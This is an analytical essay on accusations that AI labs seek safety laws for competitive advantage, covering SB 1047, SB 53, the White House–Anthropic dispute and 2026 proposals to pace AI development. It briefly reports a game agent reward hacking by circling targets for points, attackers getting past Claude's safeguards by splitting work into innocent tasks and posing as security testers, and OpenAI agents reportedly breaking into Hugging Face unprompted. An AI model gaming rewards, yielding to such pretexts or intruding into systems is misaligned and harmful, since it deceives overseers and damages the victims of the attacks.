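| OpenAI | Opposed | Frontier AI affects national security, so Congress should regulate it | Would have had to comply; sells access to private models |
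| Google | Opposed | Liability for developers, according to its trade group | Would have had to comply; sells private models and cloud computing |
| Meta | Opposed | No agreed safety tests; harm to open models and small firms | Releases open weights |
| Anthropic, July | Support only if amended | Too much enforcement before any harm had occurred | Would have had to comply; already had a safety policy of the required kind |
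| Anthropic, August | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Makes companies adopt safety plans and be honest about them | The same |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Burdens on start-ups and open models | Investments in nearly 100 AI developers |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | Vague terms and a threat to open models | Investments in start-ups |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Governments should regulate AI like other risky products | Owned xAI, a rival of OpenAI that the bill would have covered |
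| Hinton and Bengio | Supported | Catastrophic risk calls for binding rules | Scientific reputation; neither ran a lab |
| Ng, LeCun and Li | Opposed | Harm to research and open models | Ng invested in start-ups, LeCun worked for Meta, and Li was building a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz backed |
| Sponsoring groups | Supported | Voluntary promises are not enough | Influence and donor funding |

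Musk announced his support for the bill on X on 26 August, calling it a tough decision. He had warned about AI for a decade and was now trying to catch up with OpenAI. The bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI as on its larger competitors, so it is not obvious that he had much to gain.

Some opponents had less money at stake. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in raising objections on behalf of open-source developers. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design.

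### Anthropic's two letters

If any lab used the bill to its advantage, it was most likely Anthropic, the only large lab to negotiate for a version it could support. Its July letter lists in unusual detail what it wanted.

Most of the requests would have weakened the bill. Anthropic wanted the state not to judge the contents of a safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a plan and tell the truth about it. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor plan had contributed, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that the field of AI safety was too young for officials to know which measures worked, and said that its own policy had proved ambiguous when it first applied the policy to a product. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no duty on cloud companies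 to identify their customers.

Wiener accepted some of these changes. He dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, removed the perjury provision and limited the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. He kept the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and much of the whistleblower protection, and added binding state rules for auditors. In August Anthropic placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It said it was "not certain" that the benefits outweighed the costs, and still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. A year later, when it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, Anthropic criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

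At least one of Anthropic's requests did favour large companies over small ones. The June draft required developers of covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices, and it banned anti-competitive discrimination in price or access. A start-up that rented computing or paid to use a lab's model might have benefited. Anthropic asked for the section to be removed, arguing that it was unrelated to catastrophic risk and could have unintended effects on the market, and Wiener removed it. Calvin attributed the change to complaints from start-ups as well as larger companies, so Anthropic's request may not have been decisive. Still, a lab opposed a rule meant to protect its customers and competitors, which fits the idea of corrosive capture better than the usual accusation.

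Anthropic also asked that courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. The final bill required courts to do this and to compare the plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Anthropic had written the industry's first such plan, so its own practices could have become part of the standard for everyone else. The advantage seems real but small, because OpenAI and Google had plans too, and a newcomer able to spend $100 million on computing could presumably write one.

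### Whether the bill would have protected the closed labs

Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies had "armies of lawyers" for this work, while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several start-ups in its portfolio had raised much more than that to train their models.

The bill's text contradicts much of this. The threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not the total a company had raised or spent, so a start-up with $300 million in the bank could have trained several $60 million models without being covered. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. But even in the June draft, before Wiener added the $10 million floor, the definition of a developer required a very large amount of fine-tuning.

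The firm expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year, citing three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, whereas a model trained from scratch had to pass 10^26. The firm also warned that better chips would bring many start-ups within reach of the threshold. Cheaper computing would let more companies perform 10^26 operations, but the bill covered a model trained from scratch only if the training also cost more than $100 million. If such a run cost $140 million and prices then halved, a newcomer could repeat it for $70 million and stay outside the bill. The exemption would have widened as computing got cheaper, unless start-ups raised their spending just as fast, as some have.

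The argument about open weights is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether the bill covered start-ups. Most start-ups build on other companies' models instead of training large ones themselves, and open models are often cheaper. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, argued that with open weights "more small players can bring their ideas to market", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. If Meta stopped releasing its best models, those small players would have to buy access from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, even if they were exempt from the bill's paperwork.

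SB 1047 did not cover the Llama models that Meta had released by July 2024, but it might soon have covered their successors. Andreessen Horowitz put the growth in training compute at 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months.

Once covered by the bill, Meta might have been unable to show reasonable care in releasing a model in cases where OpenAI could. Suppose both companies have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and both train it to refuse. OpenAI can watch for suspicious requests, block the user and repair the safeguard. Meta, having released the weights, can do none of this for copies on other people's computers, and users can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The amendments to the shutdown duty did not help Meta with this, because the duty to take care over altered versions was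 separate.

In a letter answering Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024) replied that the bill did not ban open models and that developers could already be sued if their models contributed to harm. The final text also excluded harm based on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model did not materially enable, so a developer would not have been liable for an open model that gave a terrorist no real help. The rule was meant to disadvantage developers whose models did give real help.

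The disagreement then depends on how well anyone could tell dangerous models from harmless ones. With reliable tests, the bill would have restrained only dangerous releases. Meta complained that no agreed tests existed, and without them a cautious legal department might have withheld a harmless model because it could not prove the model was safe. Closed labs would have faced the same uncertainty, but they could have released a model and corrected it later. The benefit claim therefore has some force against SB 1047 for frontier open-weight models, but very little for ordinary start-ups.

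A drafting flaw makes even this uncertain. The final bill defined a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheaply altered copies, though people's main worry about open weights was that they could be altered cheaply. The drafters may have meant the reverse. Other clauses required developers to test for the risks of later modifications in general, so a court might not have accepted the literal reading.

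### What the line-up does to the lobbying claim

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although they had the most to gain from weaker open competitors, and Anthropic spent July trying to loosen it. Their positions are evidence against the claim that the largest labs wanted safety rules to limit competition, because the bill was a good opportunity to get such rules. It had passed the Senate 32 to 1 in an earlier form, its sponsors were safety advocates with public credibility, and it threatened open-weight models more than private ones. Meta's opposition is weaker evidence, because those making the accusation had always described Meta as a victim.

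OpenAI's letter is particularly awkward for the accusers. In 2023 Altman had asked for a federal licence, a much stricter rule than anything in SB 1047. The company argued in the letter that frontier AI needed federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws". This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but the bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported concerned a safety institute, research resources and education. The company did not describe any of them as requiring a licence. Wiener complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did object to state agencies handling weapons risks, but it said little about the bill's duties.

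The accusers did not convincingly explain this opposition. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener both that the safety certificates would work "to the benefit of big tech" and that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill. It used the second point as evidence that the bill was bad, without asking why companies would oppose a bill that helped them.

Others put more of the blame on the advocates. When someone posted a list of supporting organisations with ties to effective altruism, Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune. This is a plausible account of the bill's origins, but it attributes the bill to Baptists acting on their own beliefs rather than to bootleggers, and it gives the labs no part.

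A better explanation is that a rule can hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself and still leave the company worse off. OpenAI might have gained customers if Meta had withheld its weights, but it would also have had to undergo audits, publish plans and risk a lawsuit after a disaster. It could reasonably have preferred to compete with Meta. This would support part of the benefit claim, but not the lobbying claim. Suggesting that the labs opposed the bill in public while privately wanting it doesn't help either, because that would reverse the pattern Wei and colleagues had reported.

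### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific accusation of self-interest was against Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models and launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Critics pointed out that he was promoting a law that would make large developers test their models and pay for audits, and that his company might sell them what they needed to comply.

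This was a real conflict of interest. Unlike the salaried researchers whom Andreessen had called bootleggers, a shareholder in a testing company could profit from the rule itself. The bill covered few developers, so there would have been few customers, but they were some of the richest companies in the world.

Hendrycks responded that month by announcing that he would give up his equity in Gray Swan and continue only as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their investments too. The challenge was partly rhetorical, since investing is their business, but it was fair to point out that they had far more money at stake than he did. Giving up the shares meant he could no longer profit from them, but it could not show what he had been thinking while he held them. He would have been in a better position if he had done it before anyone complained.

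The bill's history offers some evidence about motive. Hendrycks's organisation published its warning about extinction more than a year before Gray Swan's launch. The requirement for outside audits, which might have been the most valuable to a company like Gray Swan, appears in the June analysis among the amendments proposed by the Assembly committee. Audits were to start in 2028, but the final bill moved the date to 2026. Nothing public shows that Hendrycks asked for either change, though the duty to test models was central to the bill from the start.

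Hendrycks's interest also differed from the one critics usually allege. A company that sells safety tests benefits when many developers have to buy them, including the labs that a barrier to competition would protect. Hendrycks also advised Musk's xAI on safety, which gave critics another connection to examine, but xAI would have been one of the companies paying for the tests.

### Newsom's veto

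Newsom's own party was divided over the bill. The legislature passed it by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had criticised it and urged him to veto it. In his message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

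His main objection was to the threshold. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large system even for basic tasks, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made important decisions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and that could keep up with the technology.

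Newsom mentioned the danger to innovation, but not regulatory capture, moats or open weights. The accusers had complained that the bill would catch too many small developers, whereas Newsom objected that its threshold left out small models. A law that followed his reasoning could have covered companies that SB 1047 exempted, and compliance would have cost them a larger share of their revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, highlighted Newsom's objection (TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). He also argued that restrictions on use would be hard to enforce once someone had developed a dangerous system.

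The veto spared the largest developers duties that would have applied to almost nobody else. It might suggest corrosive capture, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied against the bill, but there is no public evidence that their lobbying determined Newsom's decision. He had also heard from members of Congress, academics and open-source groups.

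## The White House against Anthropic, 2025 and early 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", singled out Anthropic, saying it was using fear to capture regulators. Ng had named no company when he made the accusation in 2023, and LeCun had named the heads of three labs. Altman had since turned against licensing, which left Anthropic as the most prominent lab asking for new safety laws.

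### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

The dispute began with a speech that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published on 13 October. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared AI systems to the shapes that frighten a child in a dark bedroom, except that the AI systems turn out to be real creatures when the light comes on. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid". He gave the example of a video-game boat that he and Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The software steering it had learned to circle and hit the same target, setting the boat on fire each time, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought that today's language models had the same problem.

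His requests were modest. He wanted the public to force labs to share data on jobs and mental health and publish details about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He did not ask for licensing or limits on open weights. But he predicted that "there will surely be some crisis", and wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". An opponent could reasonably read that as a plan to use alarm to get stricter laws later.

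Sacks wrote on X the next day that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Much of the anger was over state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on such laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic had called the moratorium "too blunt". After the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California safety bill. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, two weeks before Clark published his speech.

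The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI regulation is hard to defend. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, chatbots or automated hiring, and Anthropic had no visible part in most of them. Even SB 53 had its own sponsors, including the youth group Encode, and had passed the state Senate 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it.

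Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, made a narrower complaint. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). This complaint is stronger because most leading American labs are based in California, so its legislature can set rules for much of the industry without the consent of voters elsewhere.

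Sacks had interests too. Gizmodo pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Axios asked whether he and his colleagues were hypocritical to complain of capture when their own money came from Silicon Valley. It also asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

### How Anthropic answered

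Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan, preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and had opposed only one provision of the budget bill, a provision the Senate then rejected 99 to 1.

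Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't apply to those that train competing models or would rather use a free open model than pay Anthropic.

Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". Sacks denied targeting it. Nolan reported that Sacks pointed to the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

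### What SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 53 divides developers by computing power and revenue, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

| Developer | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations | None | None |
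| Has trained such a model; revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | None |
| Has trained such a model; revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk tests, and report regularly to the state on risks from models used inside the company | $1 million per violation |

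The "basic facts" include the model's release date, its languages and its intended uses. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

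The company must explain in its safety framework how it tests for such risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models or require official approval before release. A company can mostly choose its own rules, but the attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks them.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also removed contractors, such as outside testers, from the whistleblower protections.

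### Whether SB 53 protects Anthropic

The text gives little support to Sacks's claim about start-ups. A start-up that adapts another company's model has no duties unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. Until its revenue passes $500 million, a start-up that trains its own model on that scale has only the lighter duties, and the section on fines doesn't apply to it. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a rival could raise billions of dollars and still stay below that threshold. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

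A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold bears a proportionally heavier burden than a much larger one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million and about 0.014% of $7 billion, which Amodei said was Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025. But a company can avoid the fine by publishing documents and following them, which would be a minor expense for anyone training a frontier model.

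SB 53 also avoids most of the trouble that SB 1047 caused for open weights. It imposes no shutdown duty and does not forbid releasing a risky model. Its security provisions concern unreleased weights. Business groups still wanted it to state that developers have no obligations for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified, but it does not. That uncertainty could worry Meta's lawyers, but it is much smaller than the threat of liability under SB 1047.

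The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and CCIA also objected to the exemption for small companies. They said the bill ignored small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. They may have been right about the danger, and the state's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But the business groups' proposal would have extended the law to more of the large labs' potential rivals, and Anthropic supported the exemption that prevented this.

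The law probably does help Anthropic against other large labs. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did the kind of testing and disclosure the bill required, so complying would cost it little, while a competitor that published less would have to catch up. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic argued that without the law, labs might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The law would protect Anthropic from rivals who saved money that way, and it would also protect the public if the programmes work. Wiener's office made a similar argument in a California State Senate press release, saying the bill would turn the labs' voluntary commitments into a "level playing field".

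The lobbying claim, by contrast, is true here. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. He told KQED in September, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". Five weeks later Sacks accused the company of stifling competition, though the exemption weakened that accusation.

### LeCun and the cyberattack report

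On 13 November LeCun repeated his own accusation after Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an attack carried out with Claude. Anthropic said a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords.

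Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also disclosed that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun replied that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that open models would be "regulated out of existence", as quoted by The Stack.

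Several security experts also doubted the report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the evidence fitted advanced automation better than true autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, thought the attacks were trivial but that Claude's coordination of them was new and frightening. Anthropic also corrected its account of the attack's speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

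These objections concern how much Claude did and how well Anthropic documented it. They do not show that Anthropic wanted to ban open models. The attackers got past the safeguards on Claude, a closed model running on Anthropic's own servers, and a company trying to show that closed models are safer would be unlikely to invent such an incident. In its announcement, Anthropic recommended better safeguards and more sharing of information about threats, and did not ask for restrictions on open weights.

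LeCun could answer that the story still favours closed labs, because Anthropic noticed the attackers and banned their accounts, which the developer of an open model could not have done. A legislator might therefore conclude that open weights are too dangerous to allow. That is a reason to watch what Anthropic asks for next, but the report is very weak evidence of what it had already asked for. The general warning also looks more justified than the critics might have expected, since by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without attackers directing them.

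### OpenAI's subpoenas

While Sacks was accusing Anthropic of using advocates' fears for profit, OpenAI suspected that some advocates were working for its competitors. In August 2025 it subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin had worked on SB 1047, and Encode was sponsoring SB 53. Encode had also criticised OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, a plan that Elon Musk was fighting in court.

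OpenAI wanted documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. In an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he described a sheriff's deputy arriving with the subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the story publicly.

Other critics of the restructuring received similar demands. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that OpenAI had asked for all of its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. He told The Decoder that if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Gizmodo reported that an OpenAI representative, on a call with non-profits opposed to the restructuring, suggested that competitors were funding them and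 asked those groups to "reveal themselves".

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said using a sheriff was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments about harmonising it with other standards.

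The question about Musk was legitimate, because he owned a rival lab, was suing OpenAI, and had good reason to help its critics. But finding out who funds a group doesn't require its correspondence with lawmakers and journalists, and answering such a demand can take up a lot of a small non-profit's time and leave it with large legal bills. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta, and The Decoder called the suspected connection unsubstantiated.

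Encode's case shows how loosely people were using the accusation. Those who saw SB 53 as Anthropic's project would have counted Encode among Anthropic's helpers, while OpenAI was asking whether Encode worked for Musk or Zuckerberg. Both suspicions started from the possibility that a company might benefit from Encode's work, which Carpenter and Moss consider the weakest kind of evidence.

### Political money

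By then, both sides were spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, with his wife, Anna. The committee said it raised $125 million in 2025. It described its opponents as a "vast force" trying to slow down AI and "erect a patchwork of regulation". Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own committees.

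On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong federal rules. The gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in 2025.

Anthropic's donation is direct evidence that it was trying to influence Congress, as its critics said. However, its opponents had a larger fund, and much of that money came from the firm that had popularised the capture accusation and from Brockman, the president of a frontier lab. Brockman's donations don't fit the claim that large AI companies want strict rules to protect them from competition.

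### The push for preemption

After the moratorium failed, the administration tried other ways to block state laws. Its allies in Congress could not get preemption into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot displace state laws by itself, so Trump also used it to direct Sacks and a colleague to prepare legislation. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed undue burdens.

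The case for one national standard is reasonable, and Anthropic says it wants one too. A small company may struggle to follow many different state laws on hiring or chatbots, and those laws do not all exempt start-ups. SB 53 allows the state to accept a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

The disagreement is over what would replace the state laws. If Congress preempted SB 53 without adopting similar duties, start-ups would gain almost nothing, because the law hardly applies to them. The relief would go to the largest labs, including Anthropic. Carpenter and Moss's example of corrosive capture had the same structure, with federal agencies shielding national banks from state mortgage laws. This similarity doesn't establish that any AI company captured the White House, but Sacks's critics would have about as much evidence for that accusation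 as he had for his against Anthropic.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had been the first major lab to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### The Pentagon dispute

Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in December 2025 to try to repair relations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*), but within three months relations were far worse.

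Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Defense Department began in July 2025. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials replied that they had no plans for illegal surveillance and that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night.

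The department made the designation formal in early March, restricting military contractors' use of Claude. The government had previously reserved such measures for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

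### Which government Anthropic could have captured

The president has told every agency to stop using Anthropic, so the company has clearly not captured the executive branch. The conflict continued into the summer, when *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that experts feared labs would remove useful defensive abilities from their models to avoid punishment.

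The accusers can coherently answer that Anthropic was never trying to capture the Trump administration. Sacks had complained about the states from the start, and Krishnan about California in particular. A company can lose badly in Washington and still get the law it wants in Sacramento, and it can fund campaigns to elect a friendlier Congress. Railways and banks have often had more influence over one level of government than another.

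But this answer makes the charge much smaller. In Congress, Anthropic was on the winning side of the moratorium vote alongside 40 state attorneys general and nearly every senator, so its influence is hard to detect. In California it did help pass a law, but that law places its heaviest duties on Anthropic and a handful of companies of similar size. Sacks had left his White House post by August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that he was still calling Amodei's strategy regulatory capture.

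Anthropic may have gained from the conflict in another way. Axios suggested in 2025 that the company's stance would help it recruit researchers who care about safety, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart in the days after the Pentagon dispute became public. A reputation for resisting the government can be worth a lot of money because it attracts customers and staff, but it doesn't keep competitors out of the market.

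## The proposals to pace AI development, 2026

Between June and September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for outside testing of the most capable AI models. Amodei then proposed that the leading companies slow down together. These requests make the claim that AI companies lobby for regulation much easier to support than it was in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI sought lighter rules in Europe and OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047.

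| Date | Proposal | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei asks for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases | Developers above a threshold of computing power, especially those that publish their weights |
| By 14 July | Altman and Hassabis propose bodies to certify or test models | Frontier labs, and newcomers with less experience of such procedures |
| 24 July | Nvidia, Microsoft and others ask policymakers to promote open weights | Labs that sell access to closed models, and the public if an open model proved dangerous |
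| 28 July | Lab employees ask for the means to slow AI development | Governments at first; later the leading labs, their suppliers and investors, and people waiting for AI's benefits |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes resident inspectors and coordinated limits | Anthropic immediately, and other frontier labs if governments required it |

### From disclosure to blocked releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic now wanted more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an alarming ability to find security flaws.

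Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester, either a government agency or an authorised private organisation, would examine any AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

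This is close to the licence that Altman requested in 2023, since a company that must pass a test before release in practice needs permission. The essay gave no figure for the threshold and mentioned no exemption based on revenue. Start-ups that adapt other companies' models would probably have had little to fear. Developers of open weights would have had a familiar problem, because no government can reverse an open release, so a sensible regulator would be stricter before an open release than before a closed one. That would be defensible on safety grounds but would still favour closed labs.

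Hassabis and Altman wanted different institutions. Hassabis based his proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Altman took the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model. He proposed an American-led forum that would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. A year earlier, he had told the Senate that a system of prior approval would be disastrous.

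Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that the three labs already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Another weakness of Hassabis's plan is that the companies under review would pay the reviewer.

The labs also had a reason, unrelated to competitors, to want rules: the Trump administration had begun restricting models without a settled procedure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company facing such restrictions might prefer a predictable test.

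### The open-weights letter

In mid-July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, on 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies, including Meta and Palantir, in urging policymakers to promote open weights. Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) that wider use of such models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. The companies argued that open models would keep the United States ahead, but did not mention China or Moonshot.

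OpenAI and Google also signed the statement, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. This is some evidence that the closed labs were not united against open models, although signing a general statement commits a company to little. Anthropic was not among the signers that Axios named. On 27 July Amodei called for compulsory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He said these controls would address China's progress with open-weight models, but he did not support a ban on such models.

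Sacks had by then left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. On a podcast that month, he attacked the idea of treating Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quoted him as saying this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He cited two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on an earlier Kimi model. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition."

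Sacks had a good point about the effect of such restrictions. An American start-up that couldn't use a cheap Chinese model might have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI instead, so Anthropic would gain whether or not its complaints about distillation were justified. This is some of the better evidence for the benefit claim in 2026, but it concerns trade and intellectual property more than the safety tests Sacks usually complained about.

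### The employees' statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and so improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

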